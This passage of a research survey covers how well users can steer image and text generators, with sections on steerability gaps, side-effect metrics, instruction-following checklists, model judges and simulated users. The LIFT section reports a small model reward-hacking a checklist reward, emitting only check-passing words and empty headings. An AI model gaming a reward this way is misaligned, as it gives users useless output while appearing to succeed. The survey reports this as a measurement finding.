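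People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the improvement. The rest came from the prompts of DALL-E 3 users, who had learned by trial and error to write longer prompts. Those longer prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2.

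A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling the user. The rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the newer model. GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed what the person had asked for, which may make a picture more attractive but does not help someone who wants a particular one. A developer who tested only picture quality could easily have counted the rewriting as an improvement.

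The targets in this experiment came from stock image sites, so the models may not have been able to draw all of them. DALL-E 3 may have done better with old prompts because it could draw more of the targets, or because it followed the same words more closely. Replaying the prompts cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Splitting the user's shortfall

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model can make from what a user can get it to make. Suppose a designer wants a picture of a lighthouse, and the ideal picture would score 10 by the designer's own standards. The generator draws lamps badly, so the best picture it can produce would score 8. After several prompts, the designer has a picture that scores 5. The shortfall of 5 points divides as follows:

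10 − 5 = (10 − 8) + (8 − 5)

The producibility gap is 10 − 8 = 2 points, which no prompt could have recovered. The steerability gap is 8 − 5 = 3 points, which the designer lost by not reaching the best available picture.

In general, let *r* be the score a user would give to any output, *X* the set of all possible outputs, *S* the set the model can produce, and *h* the output the user ends up with. Then

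max*ₓ* *r* − *r*(*h*) = (max*ₓ* *r* − max*ₛ* *r*) + (max*ₛ* *r* − *r*(*h*)),

where max*ₓ* and max*ₛ* denote the highest score within *X* and *S*. Neither gap can be negative, because *S* is part of *X* and *h* belongs to *S*. A model's overall performance is the average over all the users and goals it serves.

The split matters because the two gaps need different remedies. Developers might narrow the producibility gap with better training data and the steerability gap with a better interface. Vafa and colleagues point out that the usual quality measures for image generators concern only what a model can produce. A model could be capable of every picture people want and still give them bad ones. Conversely, a model that always returned the same picture would be perfectly steerable and almost useless. (In related work, *GenCtrl* (2026) offers a formal method for estimating which outputs a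 model's controls can reach, and describes controllability as fragile.)

Measuring the steerability gap directly requires knowing the user's scoring function and finding the best output the model can make, which could mean searching through an enormous number of prompts. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by using one of the model's own outputs as the target. They generate a picture *g*, show it to a person and ask them to reproduce it with the same model. The score of any picture *x* is then −*d*(*g*, *x*), where *d* is how different people judge the two pictures to be. The best possible score is zero, because the target is at distance zero from itself, and the model can reach that score because it has already produced the target. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and the steerability gap is *d*(*g*, *h*), the distance between the target and the person's result *h*.

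If the designer's own generator had produced the lighthouse image, the best achievable score would have been 10, and the whole shortfall of 5 would have been due to steering. With a target from a stock image site, an evaluator would see the same shortfall but couldn't tell how much was due to steering and how much to the limits of what the generator can produce.

This method isolates the steerability gap but does not separate its causes, which include details the person failed to describe, details the model ignored, and chance. Even the prompt that produced the target would probably give a different picture with a new seed. An evaluator could estimate the effect of chance by resubmitting that prompt several times and measuring how close the results come to the target.

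### Ten image generators

Vafa and colleagues tested ten image generators: DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, two Flux models, Ideogram 2 Turbo and Photon Flash. They made 554 targets by giving the models detailed captions, then asked 277 people to reproduce them. Each person saw a target and had five attempts at it, without a similarity score. Other people judged the results by imagining that they had wanted the target and received the reproduction instead. They rated 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory, and would have been very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%.

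Photon Flash got the highest similarity ratings and DALL-E 2 the lowest, although most of the differences were small. This ranking does not show which generator a user should choose, because the targets for each model were its own images, and images from a model with a narrow range are easier to reproduce. Vafa and colleagues showed this by restricting a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to one, two or three seeds. People steered the restricted versions more accurately, but could not get as close to pictures from other generators with them.

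The raters also judged whether each prompt better described the target or the picture it had produced. If a generator rendered prompts perfectly, its pictures should fit the words at least as well as the target does. The raters chose the target as the better fit for 54% of first prompts and 62% of last ones. The first figure is close to an even split, but the second suggests that people described the target well enough and the models failed to follow the prompts. Better advice on writing prompts would not fix that part of the gap.

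People's later attempts were only somewhat better than their first. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

### Learning or luck

Someone who makes five attempts may do better by learning how the model responds or just by having more chances to get lucky. To estimate the effect of luck, Vafa and colleagues took the first prompt from each of 100 recorded sessions and asked GPT-4o for several more detailed versions, without showing it the target or the picture that the prompt had produced. The best picture from these rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement when GPT-4o made as many rewrites as the person had, and 87% when it made 20.

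This comparison uses each session's best attempt, as scored by an automatic similarity measure called DreamSim, whereas the raters compared first and last pictures. It also doesn't show that exactly half of what people achieved was luck, because GPT-4o was instructed to add detail, which may help with most pictures, and every rewrite also used a new random seed. Resubmitting the first prompt unchanged would show how much of the gain comes from new seeds alone. Still, anyone who claims that users learn to steer a model during a session should have to show more improvement than a baseline like this one. Many studies of prompting report only that results improved over time.

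The blind rewrites also help to explain the ArtWhisperer results. Edits that are about as likely to hurt as to help can still add up to progress if the person keeps the good pictures and discards the bad ones. The game's score made it easier to tell which pictures to keep, and its fixed seed meant that changes in the picture came from changes in the prompt. Users of ordinary image generators usually have neither a score nor a fixed seed.

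### Steering text

In a smaller study, Vafa and colleagues applied the method to language models. They asked a model to rewrite a news headline in a distinctive style, then asked people to get the same model to turn the original into that rewrite. The study covered 118 target headlines, 62 participants and five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one result in five. There was no sign of improvement across attempts, as raters judged the last headline closer to the target than the first in 47% of cases (standard error 3 points).

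The researchers did not let participants use words from the target unless the original headline also contained them. Without this rule, participants could have told the model to print the target. Instead, they had to describe it indirectly. One participant, whose target called an actor's son the "progeny" of a television icon, asked for a sceptical scientific tone, then for hints of a parent-child relationship, then for less fancy words. A real user who wanted the word "progeny" would type it, so the study is weak evidence that people cannot control the wording of a text. It does suggest that they find style hard to specify through description alone.

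### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Most people can tell which of two pictures is closer to a target, even if they can't say why. Vafa and colleagues used this ability in another experiment. Each participant wrote only one prompt, and the system generated a picture from it. In each of four rounds, the system then offered two variations on the current picture, made by mixing some new noise into the noise the generator had started from, and the participant chose one or kept the current picture.

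Variations may all look alike if they are small, or lose what was already right if they are large, so the researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to decide how much the variations should differ in each round. They trained the system on 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program always chose the picture closest to the target according to DreamSim. Then 500 people tried to match either ordinary scenes or geometric tile patterns, which are particularly hard to describe. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the target than the first.

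| Method | Ordinary scenes | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 62% | 67% |
| Choosing among variations sized by reinforcement learning | 74% | 71% |

The average gain in similarity was also more than twice as large with the trained system as with rewriting. But the generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, which the researchers chose because it is small and lets outsiders alter the starting noise. The comparison also favours choosing pictures over rewriting prompts, because participants who chose could keep a good picture until the end, while those who rewrote got a new one each time and were scored on the last, even if an earlier one was better. The researchers also used DreamSim both to train the system and to score the results. A fairer comparison would let both groups submit any picture they had made and ask people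 to judge it.

Some of the advantage probably comes from not having to describe the target. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), people edited textures with Nano Banana, a much newer image model from Google. They praised its control when they could put the result they wanted into words, but they repeatedly named the effort of doing so as the main difficulty, even though the model follows prompts better. Systems can also offer visual choices before producing the main result. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people answered questions by choosing among pictures and rejected all the suggested answers less than 5% of the time. The suggestions may have been good, or people may have settled for what they saw.

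### Pointing at what should change

Users can also combine written instructions with pointing at the part of the result they want to change. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface for this, built on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Users could select a word, a line of code or a shape and type an instruction that applied only to that selection. They could also drag an object into a prompt instead of describing it, reuse an earlier prompt as a button, and undo any step.

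When a user selected a passage and gave an instruction about it, the interface asked the model to rewrite only that passage, then put the result back in place. This prevented side effects (changes the user did not ask for) in the rest of the text. With an ordinary chat interface, the user has to ask the model to leave the rest alone and then check that it did. One participant called such checking "basically impossible" with a long text.

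Twelve people completed editing tasks with DirectGPT and with a replica of ChatGPT that used the same model. In some tasks they had to reproduce a picture, while in others they followed an instruction such as replacing five highlighted words with synonyms.

| Average per task | DirectGPT | ChatGPT replica |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the target, rated by the participant out of 5 | 4.84 | 3.89 |
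| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Number of prompts | 1.90 | 3.67 |
| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 8% | 35% |

The improvement in closeness came from text and pictures. For code, the difference was only 0.10 points and could easily be due to chance, although participants still finished faster. Some explained that code is easy to refer to in words, such as "the first inner for loop". Pointing seems to help most when the thing to change has no convenient name.

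The study was small, and all the participants had used ChatGPT and could program. Three-quarters of the tasks involved changing particular parts of something, which is what selection is good for. Participants also rated their own results, knowing which interface they had used. Masson and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might narrow the difference and that people exploring without a target might benefit less. A model that rarely misunderstood requests would make chat more accurate, but users would still have to say which of six petals they meant.

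### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from models that process each prompt separately. Newer image generators can edit their previous picture, which should make repeated correction more effective. In *The Image Reconstruction Game*, Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, GPT-Image-1.5 from OpenAI and a Gemini 3.1 version of Nano Banana. A vision-language model acted as the user, comparing the target with the current picture and writing corrections for up to ten turns.

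Extra turns improved the pictures from the Gemini model, but made little difference to those from GPT-Image-1.5 or made them worse. When GPT-5.2 wrote the corrections for GPT-Image-1.5, the last picture was worse than the first in about a third of cases. A generator that can edit an existing picture therefore won't necessarily bring it closer to the target. These results don't show how well people would steer the same generators, because a person may not detect and describe the same differences as a model. The targets were charts, diagrams and photographs that the generators had not made, so the test also mixes the producibility and steerability gaps.

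Hakimov and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.2 could write per turn. With a limit of 10 tokens (a few words), the first picture was crude and later corrections visibly improved it. With 200 tokens, the final pictures were better, but they had improved less because the first ones were already good. A measure of improvement can therefore give a lower score to a system that starts well. An evaluator should report how close the final result is, how much it improved and how many turns it took.

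Closeness is hard to measure automatically. Human raters gave the reconstructions substantially lower scores than the AI judges did, and when choosing between first and last pictures, even the AI judge that agreed with them best did so only slightly more often than chance. In *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026), 20 people made ten attempts at each of ten targets and then ranked their own pictures. Rankings from a widely used similarity measure correlated with theirs at only 0.43. Tuning the measure on people's rankings raised this to 0.52, but the tuned version still used one standard for everyone, although one person may care most about colour and another about shape. A small gain in an automatic score may not reflect an improvement that the user would notice or value.

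These experiments suggest that the number of turns matters less than what the user can do in each one. Rewriting a prompt often replaces the whole picture, including the parts that were right. Choosing a variation lets the user keep the current result, and selecting an object leaves everything around it unchanged. Both methods did better than rewriting, though on older models and in tests that suited these methods. A system that supports steering should let users return to an earlier version and change one thing at a time. Evaluators should check that steering works, because users may keep correcting a result that is not getting closer to the target.

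### Copying a target and having a purpose

When people have to reproduce a target image, every visible detail counts toward success. Someone who needs a picture of a cat for a presentation may care about the subject and style but not which way the cat is facing. Many pictures would satisfy them, including some that a rater would call poor copies of any particular one. Raters who have no use for the picture can't know which differences matter. The 60% rate of unsatisfactory reproductions may therefore overstate how often generators fail people in ordinary use.

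In other ways the test is easier than ordinary use. Participants can check the target at any time for details, such as the number of windows, that an ordinary user may not have thought about. The test also counts it as a failure when a participant comes to prefer their own picture to the target, whereas a real user might be delighted with that picture. These differences push the failure rate in opposite directions, and nobody has established which effect is larger, so the 60% figure is best read as a result about copying a target.

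The rules of the test also exclude some sensible strategies, such as uploading the target picture to a generator that accepts images, rather than describing it in words. Participants may not do this because the target stands in for something that exists only in the user's head.

The advantage of choosing over describing may also depend on the user being able to see the target. Users who can see it only have to recognize which of two pictures is closer, whereas users without a target start with a vague idea that the options may shape. Choosing also works poorly for conditions that are easy to state but hard to see. For example, a traveller should be able to write "arrive before noon" instead of comparing pairs of itineraries to find the right flight.

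A test could come closer to ordinary use by giving participants a purpose instead of a target picture. For example, an experimenter might ask for a poster for a children's swimming class, with a private list of requirements such as a friendly tone, an indoor pool and an empty space for the date. Participants could meet these requirements in many ways and decide the remaining details themselves. The evaluator could still check each result against the list, but there would be no guarantee that the model can meet every requirement unless the experimenter first found an output from the same model that does.

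## Automatic scoring of outputs against a stated goal

Once an evaluator has written down a goal, a program or another model can score outputs against it, so there is no need to recruit users for every test. How well this works depends on the form of the goal. An evaluator can express "harder to read" as a number and the requirements for a poster as a list of yes-or-no checks.

### Goals as points in a space

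Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, expressed text-rewriting goals as numbers, using four attributes that a formula can measure: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each attribute is an axis from 0 to 1, covering the range found in a large collection of news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television synopses. Both a text and a goal are points in this space. On the difficulty axis, 0.1 is about one American school grade. The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

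Suppose a user asks a model to make a text harder to read and does not mention formality. With difficulty as the first number and formality as the second, the source text is at (0.3, 0.4) and the goal is at (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7). The steering error is the distance between the goal and the output:

√((0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.4 − 0.7)²) = √0.10 ≈ 0.32

The user cannot tell from this number what went wrong, so Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts. One part, miscalibration, is the error along the direction the user asked for. The user wanted difficulty to rise by 0.4, but it rose by 0.3. Dividing the shortfall of 0.1 by the requested change gives a miscalibration of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

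The other part lies at right angles to the request. Formality rose by 0.3, which is a side effect. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 in total, so the off-target share of the movement is 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71. (Chang and colleagues call this share "orthogonality".)

In general, for a source *s*, a goal *g* and an output *o*,

steering error = |*g* − *o*|

miscalibration = |part of (*g* − *o*) along (*g* − *s*)| / |*g* − *s*|

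off-target share = |part of (*g* − *o*) at right angles to (*g* − *s*)| / |*o* − *s*|

The last two have different denominators, so they do not add up to the steering error. The off-target share is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the change the model made. It is 0 when the model changes the text in exactly the requested direction and 0.71 when the change is 45 degrees off.

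The off-target share also rises when a model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportion. If the user wants both difficulty and formality to rise by 0.3, and the model raises only difficulty, the share is again 0.71, even though the model changed nothing the user wanted to keep. When the user requests several changes at once, a high share can therefore come from side effects, wrong proportions, or both.

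### Side effects in rewritten texts

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four attributes, chosen at random. A template put the goal into words, adding "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Chang and colleagues grouped the scores into matching bands so that a model would not lose points for failing to guess an exact number.

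The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were generally less miscalibrated, but their share of off-target changes was hardly lower, and the median share was at least 0.718 for every model. Llama 3.3 70B's error was higher when a request went against the usual pairing of difficulty and formality. It was 0.535 when one had to rise and the other fall, but 0.404 when both had to move in the same direction.

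Chang and colleagues then tried to reduce the error by improving the prompts, but this helped little. They told Llama 3.1 8B not to change anything else, asked it to explain its edits before making them, or gave it specific edits to make. Some of these prompts brought the size of the change closer to the request, but side effects remained severe.

Generating several rewrites and keeping the one nearest to the goal worked better. With four tries, the same small model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any larger model achieved with a single try. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, so this part of the shortfall was due to steerability, not producibility. But good rewrites were rare, and each further doubling of tries lowered the error by at most 0.031. The program also used the goal's coordinates to choose the best rewrite, whereas a user would have to read every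 version.

In the final experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained by reinforcement learning, using higher rewards for lower steering error. Each request changed either difficulty or formality, but not both. The table gives averages.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Off-target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 tries | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
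| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training mainly taught the model to change the text enough. It did not reduce the off-target share, but this measure unfairly favored the untrained model because that model copied the source in 13% of cases, which causes no side effects but does not help the user.

Chang and colleagues also report that training almost eliminated the difference in side effects between requests that follow the usual pairing and requests that go against it. The difference shrank mostly because side effects increased on the easier requests, which follow the pairing. The off-target share rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on those requests and fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317, on requests that go against the pairing.

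The goals were sampled evenly from the whole space of possible goals instead of being taken from requests in chat logs. People often ask for a text to be made longer and more formal, but seldom shorter and more formal. A model could do well on a test built from logs by handling the popular combinations, and its score would show little about how it handles the rare ones. Even sampling gives unusual users the same weight as typical ones, which suits a measure of control. However, the average no longer estimates how often ordinary users get a bad rewrite. In this case, the results were similar when the source texts kept their natural proportions.

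A more serious doubt is that some of the measured side effects may exist only in the formulas' scores and not for readers. One trained model made a news story less formal with phrases such as "all like super angry at this guy". The story's measured reading difficulty rose by almost three grades because the filler words lengthened the sentences, but many readers would probably not find it harder. When Chang and colleagues asked a language model which of two texts was more difficult or more formal, its answers matched the formulas 73% of the time in each case.

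The newest models in the test date from 2025, so its numbers should not be taken as estimates for current systems. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the general problem persists. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), language models played people with a given trait, and the trait changed choices it should not have affected, even when the models had instructions to stay neutral. For example, stating a preference for muted colours made models less inclined to take risks in a sales task. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control over a model's language and personality worsened as the goal became more specific. Neither study measured rewriting, so they don't show how much the error has changed since 2025.

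### Checklists of requirements

Most tests of instruction following check an output against a list of requirements instead of measuring its distance from a goal. IFEval, from 2023, has 25 types of requirement that a short program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. Leading models now score close to the maximum on it. IFBench, which is among the tests in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, uses 58 less familiar requirements to test whether models can also follow instructions unlike those in IFEval.

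Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, made the task harder by spreading requirements over a conversation. The model receives the earlier turns and writes only the last reply, which has to meet every requirement still in force. A task with *k* requirements gets the score

pass = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *vₖ*,

where each *v* is 1 if the reply meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A single miss therefore fails the whole task. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could satisfy every requirement in at least one of eight tries, so the test contains few, if any, impossible requests.

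Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the tasks that a program can check, passing 48.4%, while the average was 25.1%. These tasks have precise requirements, such as placing a keyword at an exact position in the text. The average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one requirement to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each added requirement reduced it by about two-fifths. Models met requirements from the first turn as often as those from the last, at least in conversations of four to ten turns, so forgetting did not cause the decline.

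The models did better on requirements about tone, audience or content. Model judges found that they met 90.6% of these when each was counted separately, but a typical task had six or seven. The share of tasks on which the models met all of them ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 90.6%, but the lower range is more useful to a user who needs every requirement met.

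*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models by having them draft a document on a given topic. In most tasks, the requirements apply to particular sections, such as writing one section in German. In the rest, they all apply to the whole document. A score of 1 means that the document met every requirement.

| Model | Requirements by section | Requirements for the whole document |
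|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models meet nearly all requirements that apply to individual sections, even when one document has dozens of them. Surprisingly, they do worse when fewer requirements apply to the whole text, and even more surprisingly, the small GPT-5 nano then does as well as GPT-5.5. One possible reason is that some of these requests are contradictory. Goldstein and colleagues try to prevent conflicts when they generate each type of requirement, but they do not check the finished list for conflicts. They also do not confirm that some model can satisfy the list, as Xu and colleagues do. A low score could therefore mean that no text could meet all the requirements.

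Checklists can also reward useless outputs. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an existing set of requests, rewarding it only for meeting requirements that a program can check. The reward reached its maximum, while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some answers contained only the words needed to pass the checks, and later ones included empty section headings. The same model did not collapse in this way when the reward also covered the document's content.

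A checklist also doesn't normally detect side effects. If a user asks for a shorter text that includes the word "deadline", a reply can meet both requirements and still change the tone. The distance used by Chang and colleagues would reflect that change if tone were one of the axes. To catch such changes with a checklist, the evaluator has to list everything that should stay the same.

### Questions about pictures

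For pictures, an evaluator can have one model turn the caption into questions and another answer them from the image. A caption about a red cube on a blue table might yield a question about each colour and one about the position. *DEPICT* (2026) describes a method that uses such answers to score how well an image matches its caption, with an average of 2.7 questions per caption. Its tests include Winoground, a set of 400 examples in which two captions use the same words in a different order. A scoring method therefore has to distinguish, for example, a picture of a dog chasing a cat from one of a cat chasing a dog.

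An image can also contain everything in the caption and still misrepresent it. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) studies figures of speech that image generators draw literally. For example, a prompt compares a runner to a cheetah, and the image shows a real cheetah in the race. Checking that the runner is there would miss this mistake. The study uses a model judge that answers four questions about each image. Over 30 images, the judge's scores correlated at 0.939 with the average of 12 human raters. Individual raters agreed with each other less closely, so the judge probably predicts the average rating better than any one viewer's.

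How closely a model judge agrees with people may also depend on the question. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 91% of 120 images about whether an unwanted object was absent. Its 1-to-5 ratings of how well the image fitted the prompt had a correlation of 0.71 with theirs. A percentage and a correlation are not directly comparable, but whether an object is absent is less open to interpretation than overall fit.

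### Models as judges of goal fit

For text, the choice of judge can change the score considerably. When Xu and colleagues had three models score the same replies, a tested model's pass rate moved by an average of 7.1 percentage points depending on the judge, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. They conclude that such scores can be used to compare models under the same judge, but that a single score means little unless one knows which judge gave it. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the tasks about tone and content, but it had also written those tasks, produced the solutions that qualified them for the test, and served as one of the judges. The other two judges ranked the models almost identically, so its own judging does not explain its lead, but the selection of tasks may have helped.

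A judge also needs to know what the user wanted. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) proposed a score called "goal alignment". A judge gives 5 if the output fits the user's audience, purpose, depth and format and is ready to use, and 2 if it is generic and the user would need at least three more prompts. Peng used the score to test 5W3H, a specification design that describes a request under eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel.

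The study covered 60 tasks, three models and three kinds of prompt, for a total of 540 outputs. Short prompts averaged 4.34, full specifications in ordinary prose averaged 4.61, and specifications given as raw structured data averaged 4.09. Compared with short prompts, prose specifications raised scores by 0.90 standard deviations in business analysis but lowered them by 0.55 in travel planning.

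These comparisons are unreliable because Peng instructed the judge to infer the most likely intent when the prompt was short. A model that makes the conventional guess will then score well with a judge that makes the same guess. If a user asks for "a market analysis" but needs one for hospital managers, the prompt omits that need, so an output that fails to meet it can still score high. Peng found a similar flaw in a standard score for obeying constraints. Short prompts did well on it because they contained few constraints to break.

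### One overall score or several

*Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) started with 30 tasks, each with a full 5W3H specification. Peng then made seven more versions of each specification, removing a different heading each time, and collected 2,880 outputs from six models. DeepSeek-V3 scored each output from 1 to 5 for overall goal alignment. It also scored how well the output matched the full specification under each heading, using 0, 0.5 or 1, and Peng combined these heading scores into a weighted average.

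The two kinds of score often disagreed. A perfect 5 overall accompanied a weighted average below 0.8 in 25.7% of the Chinese outputs and 58.6% of the English outputs with complete scores. One technical document earned a 5 even though the intended audience was missing. Part of this disagreement may come from the procedure, because the judge gave its overall score before Peng revealed more of the information needed to score each heading, and so had no basis for deducting marks for the absence of conditions it had not yet been given.

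Two people then rated 60 of the outputs without knowing the judge's scores.

| How Peng selected the outputs | Number | Human average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score 5, weighted average below 0.8 | 25 | 3.12 | 5.00 |
| Overall score 5, weighted average at least 0.9 | 15 | 3.90 | 5.00 |
| Full specification | 10 | 3.90 | 4.90 |
| Overall score 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The gap between the judge's 5.00 and the raters' 3.12 comes from 25 outputs that Peng picked because the judge had given them full marks overall but lower marks under the headings, so it doesn't estimate how far model judges overrate outputs in general. The judge also scored outputs that did well on both scores about a point higher than the raters did, so only about 0.8 of the 1.88-point gap is particular to the selected group. Still, the raters gave the selected outputs nearly the same scores as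 the ones the judge had marked as poor, which is what one would expect if the overall score didn't reflect something important.

Across all 60 outputs, the judge's scores correlated more strongly with the human raters' on the weighted average of the headings (0.695) than on the overall score (0.251). There are reasons not to make too much of this. The judge gave most outputs an overall score of 5, and so little variation tends to weaken a correlation. The two raters were research collaborators, and one already knew the framework. They agreed on overall scores barely more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.006, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), though they agreed better on the headings (a correlation of 0.478).

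Scoring each requirement separately is sensible, since a low score then also shows what to fix, but it doesn't make a judge reliable. In the study by Xu and colleagues, judges answering yes or no about single requirements agreed only moderately after correcting for chance (kappas of 0.53 to 0.64). The judge in *LIFT* reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human decisions, where 1 means no errors.

### Intent Signal Theory

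*Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) proposes an explanation for why outputs can look complete but miss what the user wanted. It distinguishes four things: the intent in the user's head, a written list of conditions that stands in for that intent, the prompt, and the output. Details can disappear at each step from one to the next. An evaluator can inspect all of these except the intent.

A traveller wants to fly to Washington on Thursday, arrive before noon and have an aisle seat, and all four conditions matter equally. The prompt mentions only the city and the day, which leaves out half of the intent, so Peng's "encoding loss" is 0.5. The system books a window seat on a flight that happens to land at eleven. Every field on the booking form is filled, so "structural recovery" is 1, and a judge that checks only whether the booking is complete would give full marks. But the booking meets only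 three of the four conditions, so "fidelity recovery" is 0.75 and "intent drift" is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

Peng calls a condition public if a model can recover it from what is usual for such tasks, and private if it is particular to the user. Peng proves that no model, however capable, can recover a private condition that the prompt omits, except by a generic guess. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that processing a message cannot add information about its source. But it assumes that neither the prompt nor the model's training reveals the condition, so the conclusion is unsurprising. The theorem also applies only to a single exchange without memory or other records. An assistant booking a seat, for example, can avoid this limit by asking the user which one they want or looking up earlier bookings.

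The theory also assumes that the user has a fixed intent before writing the prompt, so it doesn't cover the undecided traveller. Its evidence comes from studies by Peng, who discloses having co-founded a company that makes software for structured prompts. Independent researchers would need to repeat the work with other headings and with people who actually want the results.

### When the stated goal is wrong

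Every score described so far measures fidelity to a written goal, whether that goal is a point, a checklist or a specification. If a user asks for a more formal letter but needs a more polite one, a perfectly formal letter will have a steering error of zero. The evaluator will then record a success and cannot detect the mistake from the score.

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much can go wrong when an agent follows instructions literally. In one of their examples, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". According to the shop's records, most of the payments that timed out had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly as told will charge those customers twice.

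They built 64 programming and research tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that the agent could discover by reading the project's files or running the project. The user's first instruction covered at most two of the five requirements, and in 39% of tasks it covered none. Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when they received all the requirements in writing. With only the first instruction, their first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%.

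The size of the drop partly reflects how much the researchers left out of the instructions, so it does not predict how often agents fail in ordinary work. But incomplete instructions are common. In 100 real sessions with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of first instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project.

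Agents prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt than agents prompted to take it literally. This complicates scoring, because the user did not ask for a check for double charges. Counting every unrequested change as a side effect would penalise an agent that adds this check, while rewarding initiative could excuse an agent that rewrites much of the shop's code. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by including only requirements that can be settled from the project itself. A traveller's preference for an aisle seat can't be settled that way, so testing that kind of condition requires a person or a system to answer for the traveller.

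## Tests with simulated users

A recorded conversation with one system is a poor test of another. For example, a programmer may have scolded a coding agent for saving its changes too early. If a new agent waits, the recorded complaint no longer makes sense, and nobody knows what the programmer would have said instead. Hiring people to repeat the conversation with every new system is expensive, and each person would repeat it differently. Many evaluators therefore use a simulated user, a language model with a prompt describing what the user wants, which replies to whatever the system does.

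### Revealing a request piece by piece

The simplest simulated users are given a complete request and reveal it in parts. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split up 600 requests from existing tests of coding, database queries, maths and other tasks. In one maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks how long Jay will need to get ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers over later turns. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose whichever piece best fitted the conversation, such as the answer to a question the assistant had just asked.

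The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they got a request in pieces over several messages than when they got it whole. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they scored 95.1% as high as on the original wording, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The scoring favoured the gradual version, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt.

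They ran each request ten times per model. Scores in the best runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, so a model might solve a problem in one conversation and fail at it in the next. The models tended to answer before they had the necessary information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. This is the premature execution that Jo and colleagues describe, in a setting where the answer can be checked. Reminders helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59.1 on requests in pieces and 76.6 when a final message restated every piece. It scored 90.9 when that list was the first thing it read, so the earlier turns were evidently lowering its score.

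The comparison also roughly tests specification design against iterative steering, because the system receives the same information either way. Specification performs clearly better, but the test does not measure the effort a person needs to think of everything in advance.

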